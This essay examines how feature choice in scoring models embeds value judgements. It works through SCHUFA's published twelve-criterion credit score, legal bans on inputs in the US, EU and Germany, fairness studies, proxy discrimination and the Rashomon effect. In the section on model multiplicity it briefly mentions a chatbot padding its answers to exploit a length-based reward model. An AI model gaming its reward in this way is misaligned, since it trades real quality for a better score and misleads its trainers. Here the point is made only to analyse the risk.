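The full list of features in a credit score now used across Germany is public, so anyone can check what the score rewards and ignores. SCHUFA, a private company, produces the score to assess how reliably people will pay their bills. According to Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, the company has data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, and about 11,000 companies can consult it. A low score can prevent someone from getting a loan, a flat, a phone contract or the option to pay for an online order after delivery.

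The calculation behind SCHUFA's credit score used to be a closely guarded trade secret, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026). On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that adds up points for twelve criteria, and it published the points. It dropped most of the inputs it had used before, which numbered about 250 data points according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide from the bank BBVA, or around 100 criteria according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026).

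Jäger reported in April that about a quarter of SCHUFA's partner companies would use the new score at first and half by the end of the year, but that banks would not adopt it until 2028.

### What each criterion is worth

| Criterion | Most points | Fewest points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264: none on record | 100: one just settled |
| Applications and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117: none | 0: three or more |
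| Credit checks by businesses other than banks, past 12 months | 99: none or one | 0: four or more |
| Time at current address | 94: 20 years | 0: under seven months |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81: 15 years | 0: under six months |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69: 20 years | 0: under three months |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66: none | 0: three or more |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61: no loan, or up to three years | 0: over six years |
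| Mortgage | 55: has one, or guarantees one | 0: neither |
| Identity check | 38: on record | 0: not on record |
| Age of newest credit line | 36: no credit line, or over two years | 0: under one year |
| Record with instalment loans | 19: repaid one | 0: still owes one, or failed to repay |

SCHUFA's own explanations confirm nine of these rows. Jäger took the points for new instalment loans, remaining terms and credit lines from SCHUFA's website two days after the launch. The twelve maximums add up to 999, the top of the scale.

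Payment defaults affect the score less than their maximum of 264 points implies. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the lender about the default instead. Everyone with a score therefore has at least 100 of the 264 points, and a clean record is worth at most 164 points more than a default that has just been settled. Time at an address, the age of a card and the age of a bank contract are together worth up to 244 points.

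SCHUFA handles unpaid defaults with a rule that no number of other points can offset. The rest of the score is a sum, but it doesn't use a single weight for each feature. People with no credit card get 24 points, because they pose no credit risk, while people with a new one get 0. The points then rise to 14 after six months, 23 after a year, 59 after five years and 81 after fifteen. One weight on the card's age could not produce a drop followed by a rise. On this criterion, people score lower with a first card than with none until the card is about two years old.

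### A newcomer with savings

Suppose a woman moves to Germany with €200,000 in savings, no debts and no mortgage. She rents a flat, opens a current account with an overdraft and gets a credit card, all in the same month. The best score she can have is:

| Criterion | Her situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 |
| Account and card applications | Two within 28 days, which count as one | 82 |
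| Other credit checks | One at most | 99 |
| Time at address | New | 0 |
| Oldest credit card | New | 0 |
| Oldest bank contract | New | 0 |
| New instalment loans | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term | No loan | 61 |
| Mortgage | None | 0 |
| Identity check | Done by her bank | 38 |
| Newest credit line | None | 36 |
| Record with instalment loans | Never had one | 9 |
| Total | | 655 |

Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists the bands into which scores fall. A score from 642 to 708 is "acceptable", the third of four bands, and indicates a slightly higher risk of default. (New residents often have no score during their first few months, so a lender might not receive a figure this early. After three months, her account adds 3 points.)

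She would still score 655 if she had €400,000 in savings. Two applicants who differ only in their savings have the same value for every criterion, so they would get the same score even if the points were changed.

Other details of her situation do change her score. If she applies for the card five weeks after opening the account, the applications count separately and her score falls to 617, which is only "sufficient". If she doesn't get a card, her score rises to 679.

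Taking out a mortgage would add 55 points to her score and bring it to 710, which is "good", but buying a flat with cash would add nothing. SCHUFA explains that people with mortgages default less often, because banks examine them especially closely and getting a mortgage usually requires stable finances. Having a mortgage is therefore a proxy for financial stability, which isn't one of the twelve criteria, much as length stood in for accuracy in the omitted-variable example. The proxy misses financially stable people who never needed to borrow.

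If she keeps the same flat, account and card for ten years and applies for nothing else, she can reach 876 points, well inside the top band. Her score would be the same even if she had spent all her savings by then, as long as she had paid her bills.

### What people objected to

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) collected complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (June 2026), one man reports that he has more than €300,000 available at any time and no debts. His score was 695, 14 points short of "good", and he considered himself harmed by it.

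The published points partly explain this result. He scored 304 points below the maximum, and more savings would not have recovered any of those points. He had no debts and so no mortgage, which accounts for 55 of them unless he was guaranteeing someone else's mortgage. The study doesn't give his points for each criterion, but he must have lost the other 249 on things like recent applications, a recent move or a settled default.

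Most of the other objections concerned criteria on the list. One person asked what their home had to do with their finances. Another, who regularly compared prices, objected to losing points for changing providers. A third complained that the credit card criterion favours people who have lived on credit for a long time. A 22-year-old felt that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks.

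Anyone can now calculate how many points a person loses under these criteria. A person who leaves an address after 20 years loses 94 points. According to SCHUFA, they regain 6 after seven months at the new address and a total of 63 after ten years, which leaves them 31 points short. Someone who settles a default starts 164 points down but regains them all after three years, when SCHUFA deletes the record. Moving can therefore lower a score for longer than a settled default does. Probably no one would have noticed this while the formula was secret.

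The number of points someone loses for changing electricity or phone providers depends on timing. SCHUFA deducts nothing for one credit check a year from outside banking, and checks within 28 days of each other count as one. It deducts 28 points for two separate checks, 59 for three and all 99 for four.

Changing banks can lower a score by more. Someone who had made no other applications that year loses 35 points for opening the new account. If the old account was 20 years old and their only bank contract, they could lose another 69 by closing it. vzbv notes that data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting contracts indefinitely after they end, and that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

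Some scores were still hard to understand after SCHUFA published the formula. Some people who asked why their score had fallen received only general explanations. One wanted to correct the record of how long they had lived at their address, and SCHUFA asked for a registration certificate that they would have to pay for.

vzbv also heard from people who felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. SCHUFA itself advises people to choose financial products they can keep for a long time and to take out one large loan rather than several small ones. Following this advice can raise someone's score without making them any more likely to pay, and may leave them with an expensive account. If many people kept old accounts for this reason, the age of an account would probably become a weaker sign of reliability.

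vzbv describes these complaints as detailed accounts of particularly striking cases and says they can't be used to judge how common any of the problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. People whose scores improved had little reason to visit an advice centre.

### SCHUFA's defence

SCHUFA justifies its criteria with statistics on defaults. It reports that people who moved recently are more likely to have trouble paying, and that defaults are more common among people who have had several credit checks. This is a reasonable answer to the person who asked about their home, because a recent move can help predict defaults even if moving never causes anyone to miss a payment.

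SCHUFA's explanations give only the direction of each effect, not how much more often recent movers default, so outsiders can't judge whether 94 points is a fair difference. The statistics are also not enough to establish that moving itself should affect the score. If people with unstable incomes move more often, a recent move is partly a proxy for unstable income, and the score penalises someone with a secure income who moves for a better job.

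SCHUFA also notes that banks use other data besides its score. Jäger reports that some banks have their own criteria and check income, other regular receipts and spending. This helps the newcomer a lot when she applies for a loan, because the bank can ask about her savings. It helps her less with a phone company or an online shop, which may check only the score.

SCHUFA says that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score. The points make this plausible. A 22-year-old who opened an account at 18, has no credit card, has never borrowed and moved two months ago can have 737 points, which is "good", even with no points for the address.

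Another argument in SCHUFA's favour is that people can now check some of its statements. SCHUFA says it reduced the weight of credit inquiries from 40% in its previous bank score to around 20%. The two criteria for inquiries are worth 117 + 99 = 216 of the 999 points, or 22%, so the figure of around 20% is right. Nobody outside the company can check the 40% figure in the same way.

The older scores were much harder to contest. SCHUFA's description of its earlier scores for particular industries lists types of data, such as past defaults and use of credit, but not how many points each was worth. Schaaf writes that consumer advocates have regularly taken the company to court over its "black box". Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the SCHUFA score in October 2026, seven months after the new score began. A person who loses points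 under the new system can identify the criterion responsible and dispute it without first suing to find out what it is.

### Accuracy before and after the change

SCHUFA's explanations contain no figures on how well the new score predicts defaults or how it compares with the scores it replaced. No one else appears to have published a comparison either.

It is therefore unclear how much accuracy the score lost when SCHUFA shortened the list. If most of the dropped data repeated what the twelve criteria already record, the new score could predict almost as well as the old ones. If some of it showed that people were reliable when the twelve criteria don't, those people now have worse scores than they should. A fair test would compare how well the old and new scores predict which of the same people later default. SCHUFA could publish the results separately for groups such as newcomers and people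 who have recently moved, since a small average loss of accuracy could hide a large loss for a few people.

heise online's *NextGen Scoring* describes SCHUFA's plan to replace more than 50 different scores with one, based on about 10 to 15 factors, so that people could follow the calculation. SCHUFA says it made this possible by reducing the number of criteria and ensuring that their effects are easy to understand. Because accuracy was not the only aim, SCHUFA might have left out a criterion that predicted defaults well but was difficult to explain. The published points aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

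The points don't give a probability of default either. PwC Legal says the change from a percentage to points lets consumers recalculate their scores, and SCHUFA says it gave up percentages for clarity. The newcomer can add up her 655 points in a minute, but she can't work out from them what percentage of people with the same score fail to pay, which is what a lender most wants to know.

### Scores outside the published formula

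In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that banks could also buy a mortgage score from SCHUFA that uses different features and weights. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary on their research, adds that business customers can get further data from a pool of up to 40 items, such as how many loans a person has and how much they owe on loans and leases. More specialised scores are to follow.

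IT Finanzmagazin, which had welcomed the new score, complains that SCHUFA promised people complete transparency while offering businesses information that the public score doesn't include. The magazine does not object to lenders using more data, since a bank that assessed a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan would be taking a foolish risk. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity.

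The extra items bypass the named criteria, like the side channel in a concept bottleneck model. An applicant could recompute their public score correctly and still not know why the bank refused them a mortgage.

They would also find it hard to argue about what the public score leaves out. Complaints about moving and switching became much more specific once each had a number, but SCHUFA has not given numbers for the criteria it dropped. The man with €300,000 could tell that the score ignored his savings only because he already knew about them and thought they should count. Someone with an equally good but less obvious sign of reliability, perhaps one that the older scores used, might never realise that the new score leaves it out.

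Schaaf reports that since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. Savings do not affect the public score, so a list of its strongest influences would not include them.

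## Leaving features out on purpose

Legislators and designers sometimes leave out features such as sex, origin or neighbourhood because they think no lender should judge people by them, even if those features predict who will repay. Leaving out sex guarantees, by the equal-features test, that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score, whatever weights the lender chooses.

### What lenders may not use

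PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* lists eight characteristics that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, makes a partial exception for age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them.

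Regulation B also used to refer to an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantaged a protected group much more than others. This form of discrimination is called disparate impact. The passage dated from 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed it. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Since 21 July, the regulation has stated that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree.

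A US lender still can't use race as a feature. But if it uses another feature that happens to correlate with race, the agency no longer treats the unequal effect as a violation in itself. Choosing a feature as a stand-in for race would presumably still count as discrimination.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 requires lenders to assess income, spending and other economic circumstances, and lets them consider assets and debts. According to a European Parliament summary, lenders may not use social networks as a source of information, or use the "special categories" of data under EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026, as the Austrian Parliament notes.

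Germany's law implementing the directive goes further. Published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), it adds § 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since the same day. The section covers scores that predict a person's behaviour or ability to pay. These scores may not use age, sex, name, address data, the special categories of data, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts, even if these data would improve the prediction. Companies must also be able to show, with a recognised statistical method, that the data they do use matter for the prediction.

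| Data | US Act | EU directive | Germany's § 37a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Religion | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sex | Forbidden | Not named | Forbidden |
| Age | Limited use | Not named | Forbidden |
| Marital status | Forbidden | Not named | Not named |
| Health | Not named | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Social network data | Not named | Forbidden | Forbidden |
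| Address | Not named | Not named | Forbidden |
| Bank account payments | Not named | Not named | Forbidden |

(The table covers only these rules on data. Other discrimination law may still forbid a use that they don't name.)

The German list excludes features for different reasons. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the parliamentary committee that drafted § 37a explains that age, sex and names could lead to discriminatory results. It excludes account payments for privacy, because they reveal so much about how a person lives. The previous law let companies use addresses as long as a score did not rest on them alone. The committee concluded that this rule did too little against discrimination and was easy to get around, since companies could comply by adding any other feature.

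#### How far the German ban reaches

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and § 37a is a conditional exception to that right. Germany's data protection authorities explained the section's scope on 26 November 2026 in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They concluded that it applies directly only to automated decisions and leaves in place two other exceptions, for decisions that a contract makes necessary and for people who give explicit consent. Elsewhere, they said, companies should still consider the reasons behind the list when they weigh their own interests against a person's.

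The far-right AfD party used the consent exception to argue against the whole section. The party said that if a score contains less information, borrowers will agree to the use of the forbidden data to get better terms. This objection is serious because people whose bank statements look good have the most to gain from consenting, so a lender could start to treat refusal as a bad sign. Consent would then not really be voluntary. How often this happens will depend on how strictly the authorities and courts judge such consent.

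Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that a ban without exceptions on using address and account data would endanger fraud prevention and harm consumers. The Bundestag committee replied that § 37a does not cover measures against fraud, such as online shops' automatic address checks.

Section 37a also doesn't define "address data". The SCHUFA score uses the length of time a person has lived at their address. SCHUFA needs address records to calculate this, but the result contains no information about the neighbourhood, so whether it counts as address data is open to dispute.

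### Which inputs people consider fair

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 people about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The possible inputs came from a questionnaire used in American courts and included the defendant's criminal record, the criminal records of family and friends, education and neighbourhood safety.

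The researchers asked whether each input was fair, and also what people believed about it. They proposed eight properties that might matter:

- whether the input is reliable
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether the person chose it
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it could create a vicious circle
- whether using it could produce unequal results between groups
- whether membership of a sensitive group causes it

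The researchers could use a person's answers about these properties to predict, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would call the input fair. Only some of the eight properties concern prediction. For example, a brother's criminal record may be relevant to a defendant's risk, but the defendant did not choose it.

People disagreed considerably about which inputs were fair. Since one set of properties predicted different people's judgements well, much of this disagreement probably comes from different beliefs about the inputs. Two people may share a standard of fairness and still give opposite answers if one thinks a dangerous neighbourhood causes crime and the other thinks it only attracts more police. Evidence could settle some of these disputes.

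In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use different kinds of data, including credit scores, web browsing history and how often a person had moved. Kiviat told respondents that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults, so their answers depended less on their own beliefs about accuracy. They still drew strong moral distinctions between the kinds of data.

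Their written explanations relied on two ideas. One was whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome. Someone in vzbv's collection of complaints about SCHUFA made the same objection when they asked what their home had to do with their finances. The other was whether a category lumped together people who differ morally. A count of recent moves, for instance, treats someone evicted for unpaid rent like someone who moved to care for a parent.

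Someone who sees no connection between moving and repaying will want to delete the feature, but someone who objects to treating everyone who moves the same way may be satisfied if the lender adds another feature, such as the reason for the move. Ratings of one kind of data at a time can't show which change people would prefer, or how many creditworthy applicants they would let a lender turn away to keep a feature out.

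### How a banned input keeps its influence

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that regulators can no longer prevent discrimination by checking a lender's inputs. If a lender removes one feature but still has many others and a flexible model, the remaining features can together stand in for the missing one.

For example, suppose a lender has equally many borrowers in groups A and B, and 5% of A and 9% of B default. The lender is not allowed to use group membership, but it knows who has a prepaid phone, and 20% of A and 60% of B have one. Within each group, borrowers with prepaid phones default at the same rate as the others.

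Three quarters of prepaid users belong to B, so 8.0% of them default. Only a third of the other applicants belong to B, and 6.3% of them default. A model fitted to these records will charge prepaid users more, even though having a prepaid phone doesn't affect whether they default. This is omitted-variable bias, caused here by a rule meant to protect people. On average the model predicts a risk of 6.7% for A and 7.3% for B, so it recovers one sixth of the four-point difference between the groups. With five such features, unrelated to one another within each group, it would recover 53%.

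Gillis tested her argument by simulating algorithmic pricing on a detailed dataset of mortgages. Leaving out race did not ensure that the model ignored it, because many other inputs were correlated with race. She also found that including protected characteristics can reduce outcome differences between groups. This can happen, for example, when a feature means different things in different groups, because a model with group membership as an input can weight the feature differently for each group.

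She rejects three ways of rescuing the old approach. Banning proxies as well as the protected characteristic is difficult because nearly every useful input is a proxy to some degree. Income, for example, is correlated with race in the United States, but it also matters greatly to whether someone can afford a loan. Limiting lenders to approved inputs has the same problem, because those inputs can also be correlated with the protected characteristic.

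The remaining approach is to remove the influence statistically. A lender could fit its model with group membership included, so that the phone gets its correct weight of zero, and then score everyone as if they belonged to an average group. In the example, every applicant would get a prediction of 7%, which is too high for A and too low for B. The lender would also have to collect the group data it is supposed to ignore.

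Gillis concludes that regulators should examine outcomes and proposes a framework that an agency such as the CFPB could adopt. Four years later, the CFPB removed the effects test, the part of its regulation that dealt with outcomes.

#### What can be said for banning inputs

Her argument is strongest for models with many inputs. When the list is short, a reader can check each input to see whether it is a proxy. Age is not among the twelve SCHUFA criteria, but hardly any 22-year-old can get full points for the age of their oldest bank contract. Age still influences the score, as Gillis would expect, but anyone can see where it enters and how much it counts.

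A ban can also serve purposes other than equal outcomes. A woman may want to know that the bank would have made the same offer to a man with her finances and record, and removing sex from the features guarantees that. It also stops a lender from knowingly setting a higher price for women. Gillis's results don't refute either point, but they show that the guarantee may mean little in practice, because the average man and the average woman differ in many of the remaining features.

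Testing outcomes also has difficulties. Somebody must record each applicant's group, which many people would rather not disclose. Somebody must also decide how large a difference in outcomes is acceptable when the groups default at different rates, and that is as much a moral decision as choosing the inputs.

### When a shorter list costs accuracy and equity

Gillis examines features that stand in for group membership. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, for a broad class of simple models, shortening the feature list can harm a disadvantaged group even when no feature records membership in that group.

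They imagine an institution that ranks applicants and admits the best until its places are full. Everyone belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Each applicant has a true value to the institution, f(x), which depends on their features x. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Once all the features are known, group membership makes no difference to an applicant's value.
- Group D is at a disadvantage throughout the range. Whenever f(x) > f(x′), the number of A applicants for each D applicant is higher at x than at x′.
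- No two different combinations of features have exactly the same value, and no averages coincide by accident.
- The simple model sorts applicants into categories by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and scores everyone in a category at its true average.

Dropping a variable produces such a model, as does using a short decision tree. Accuracy (which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call efficiency) is the average value of the people admitted. Equity is the share of those admitted who come from D.

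Their main theorem is that every simple model of this kind can be strictly improved. For any such model, some other rule does at least as well on both accuracy and equity for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

#### A college that stops reading essays

One of their illustrations is a college that no longer considers admission essays. The numbers here follow a worked example in the paper, with convenient values filled in. Of 1,000 applicants, half belong to each group:

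| Good grades | Strong essay | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 360 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 90 | 40 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 90 |
| No | No | 10 | 360 |

Only students with both good grades and a strong essay succeed at the college. (The theorem needs slightly different values for the other three rows, but tiny differences are enough.) The college has 250 places and draws lots among applicants it can't tell apart. On average, four possible rules would have these results:

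| Rule for filling 250 places | Successful students | Students from D |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades | 185 | 25 |
| Good grades, with group A first | 200 | 0 |
| Good grades and a strong essay | 250 | 7 |
| Good grades, but D applicants who also have a strong essay go first | 186 | 30 |

The last rule improves on using grades alone in both columns, as the theorem guarantees. It first admits the ten D applicants whose ability the simple rule hides. The general proof is similar. In any simple model, the institution can move some strong D applicants up from a category or some weak A applicants down from it. The hard part is showing that at least one of these moves is always possible.

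In the third row, bringing back the essay makes the college far more accurate but cuts the number of students from D from 25 to 7, because D applicants are at a disadvantage in essays too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say explicitly that the full model doesn't always beat the simple one on equity, a point readers often miss. A better rule exists, but it has to use group membership. They allow this partly because "group" may mean something a college can legitimately consider, such as coming from a poor region. If the groups are races and the institution is an American lender, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is an obstacle.

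#### An incentive to look at the group

The second row of the results illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other theorem. When the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing to its accuracy. When it stops reading them, 80% of the A applicants with good grades succeed, compared with only 20% of the D applicants with good grades. A college that cares only about success then has a reason to prefer A applicants, and if it does, D applicants get no places. The theorem is that whenever a model that ignores groups puts people of different value into one category, splitting the categories by group raises accuracy and lowers equity.

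They connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. The laws were meant to help people with convictions, but after they took effect, the racial gap in employer callbacks grew significantly. A leading interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race to guess at them.

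Banning one informative feature can make it more important to ban another. A lender with only three coarse features may predict repayment better by also using an applicant's race, which would add nothing if the lender had a complete picture of the applicant. In that case, banning the use of race changes the lender's predictions, although the remaining features can still carry some of the same information.

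The theorem has limits that matter for transparent models. In lending, nobody knows every feature that affects repayment, so the assumption that group makes no further difference is hard to check. Equity here means only the share of places that go to D, and someone who cares about how a lender treats each individual might measure it differently. The proof also does not cover weighted sums, which don't in general give every set of people with the same score their true average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave that case open, so the theorem does not apply directly to the SCHUFA score or to most linear reward models. (With good grades as its only feature, a weighted sum would rank the college's applicants exactly as the simple rule does.)

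### Newcomers and an 8% limit

Leaving out a feature can also hurt people unintentionally. Suppose 200 people with short credit histories apply for loans. Half are newcomers to the country, who have had little time to build a record, and 5% of them would default. The other half have lived there all their lives, and 15% of them would default. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted risk of default is at most 8%.

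A model whose only input is the length of the credit history predicts a 10% risk for everybody, and the lender rejects all 200 applicants. Of these, 95 newcomers and 85 others would have repaid. Whether the lender accepts the newcomers depends on who else has the same feature values. If newcomers made up 70% of the applicants, the average risk would be 8% and the lender would accept everyone, including the people with a 15% risk.

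Adding a feature for being a newcomer would let the lender accept the 100 newcomers. But this feature is close to national origin, and using it to favour newcomers puts people born in the country at a disadvantage. The 85 lifelong residents who would have repaid are still refused loans, because the model now scores them by their group.

A more personal feature can do better. Suppose 90 of the newcomers and 40 of the others have a steady income. In both groups, 3% of people with a steady income default, compared with 23% of those without one. The overall default rates are then still 5% for the newcomers and 15% for the others.

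| Features the model has | Accepted | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | Nobody | 0 |
| The same, plus newcomer status | 100 newcomers | 5 |
| The same, plus steady income | 90 newcomers and 40 others | 3.9 |

With income included, the lender makes more loans, has fewer defaults and no longer needs to know who is a newcomer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this situation, in which group membership becomes irrelevant once the model has the features that matter.

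Payments into a bank account are the easiest way to verify a steady income, but § 37a forbids German scores to use them. The same law requires a lender to check income and spending before granting a consumer loan, and the Deutscher Bundestag committee says the ban does not affect special rules of this kind. Even so, salary payments can't improve a newcomer's score.

A demand for fairness can mean ignoring certain facts about people or judging each person by what is true of them, and here the two require opposite feature sets. If lenders can't see people's bank statements, some reliable newcomers will look like poor risks, and judging every newcomer accurately requires letting the lender see more. A lender can sometimes satisfy both demands by using a permitted feature that separates reliable newcomers from poor risks, such as a record of loans repaid in another country, though that record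 would also reveal where the applicant used to live.

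## Whether choosing features is a value judgement

When Germany's legislators banned addresses and bank payments from credit scores, they knew they were making a moral decision. A designer who picks twelve criteria because they predict repayment may feel that no such decision is involved. The argument that it is has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several feature sets serve the stated purpose about equally well.
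2. They treat people differently or favour different outcomes.
3. The data do not settle which set is right.
4. Whoever chooses one of them therefore makes a value judgement, knowingly or not.

A hypothetical example shows how the premises fit together. A lender has repayment records for 100 past borrowers and knows whether each had lived at the same address for a long time and whether each had savings.

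| Borrowers | Number | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Long at address, with savings | 40 | 36 |
| Long at address, no savings | 20 | 10 |
| Recently moved, with savings | 20 | 10 |
| Recently moved, no savings | 20 | 4 |

The lender could use four simple rules for future applicants. A decision is right if it accepts someone who repays or refuses someone who doesn't. On these 100 people, the rules would have done as follows:

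| Accept people who have | Accepted | Defaults | Reliable people refused | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long time at their address | 60 | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| Savings | 60 | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| Either | 80 | 24 | 4 | 72 |
| Both | 40 | 4 | 24 | 72 |

All four rules are equally accurate. The address rule and the savings rule even make the same number of each kind of mistake, but they lead to different decisions for 40 people. For example, a newcomer with savings gets a loan only under the savings rule.

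### How common such ties are

Breiman (2001) called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 available variables, and many of the resulting models will usually have an error within 1% of the smallest. In Breiman's experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different random starting points, reached 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

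Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, worked out how far equally good models can differ in their use of a feature. Their measure, model reliance, is

reliance = error after scrambling the feature / error before

Scrambling means exchanging the feature's values between people at random, so they no longer carry information. A reliance of 1 means the model doesn't use the feature, and a reliance of 2 means its error doubles when the feature is scrambled. The researchers then calculated the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to the best.

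They applied this to 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The models predicted the COMPAS score, and a model counted as good if its error was at most about 10% higher than a reference model's.

| Features scrambled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 | 1.56 |
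| Age, number of prior offences, whether the charge is a felony | 1.77 | 3.61 |

Some good models therefore ignored race and sex, while scrambling these features could raise another good model's error by up to 56%. An analyst who objects to using race could leave it out and lose little accuracy. The second row shows that no good model of this type could do without the other three features, which limits the analyst's choice. The 10% margin is also fairly generous, and a stricter one would narrow both ranges. Since the models predicted COMPAS scores rather than new offences, the result doesn't show how much race would help to predict reoffending.

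Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect comes largely from noise, meaning that people or things with the same features can have different outcomes. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, which pushes analysts towards simpler models, more of which then look about equally good. The effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't.

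Loan defaults are noisy in this sense, and so are raters' choices between replies, so the premise that several feature sets do equally well is plausible for most of the reward models and scorecards discussed so far. It is much less plausible for a reward on arithmetic problems, where a feature set that omits whether the answer is correct would do worse.

### When equal accuracy hides a difference

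*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which equally accurate models can differ. They may give different predictions for the same person, as the lender's rules do, or they may compute the same predictions differently. In one example, two credit models gave the same prediction for every applicant in the data, but explanations attributed one model's predictions to gender and the other's to income and tax payments.

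Two models that work differently will disagree about some possible applicant, even if no such person has applied yet. The premise about different treatment can therefore still hold, although nobody in that dataset gets a different decision. Such disagreements matter more for reward models, because training searches for new replies. A reward based on length and one based on accuracy could rank every training pair identically and disagree only once the chatbot starts to pad its answers.

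*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a bank will struggle to justify refusing a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved it. Adding requirements may not remove this problem. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites research in which large neural networks still differed after developers specified further properties they wanted.

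### The cost of being wrong

More careful statistics may not break the tie, for a reason Rudner (1953) gives in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this risk of error inductive risk.

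A designer who drops a feature accepts the hypothesis that it doesn't matter. Let p be the probability that it does matter, D the harm of dropping a feature that matters, and K the harm of keeping one that doesn't, such as a longer and less readable list. Dropping the feature is the better choice when

p × D < (1 − p) × K, which is the same as p < K / (K + D)

Suppose the data leave a 10% chance that a feature matters. If the feature is whether a reply uses bullet points, wrongly dropping it (D) might do as much harm as wrongly keeping it (K). The designer should then drop it, because 10% is below the threshold of 50%. If the feature is whether a reply warns about drug interactions, D might be 99 times K. The threshold is then 1%, so the designer should keep it. The statistical evidence is the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because of how bad the designer judges each mistake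 to be.

Later philosophers have extended this reasoning to earlier stages of research, including the choice of methods and the description of data. For example, in a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in animals, researchers may have to decide whether an ambiguous growth counts as a tumour. Counting too few could leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical, and counting too many could lead to needless regulation.

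The lender can settle part of the question by weighing the two kinds of error. Accepting people with either feature is the best of the four rules if refusing a reliable person is worse than suffering a default, and requiring both features is best if a default is worse. But no weighting can favour the address rule over the savings rule, or the reverse, because each makes 14 errors of each kind. The lender needs some other reason to lend to settled residents or to savers. Even tossing a coin would mean deciding that chance is an acceptable way to choose.

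### How one company defined a good customer

Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes how such decisions were made at an American company, where one of them worked as a data scientist during six months of fieldwork. A subsidiary sold car dealers the contact details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or little credit history. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads".

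Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, which turned the task into matching people to dealers. But few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data to learn from.

The company had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve someone with a score above 500. A good lead therefore came to mean someone with a score above 500, and the task became predicting who those people were.

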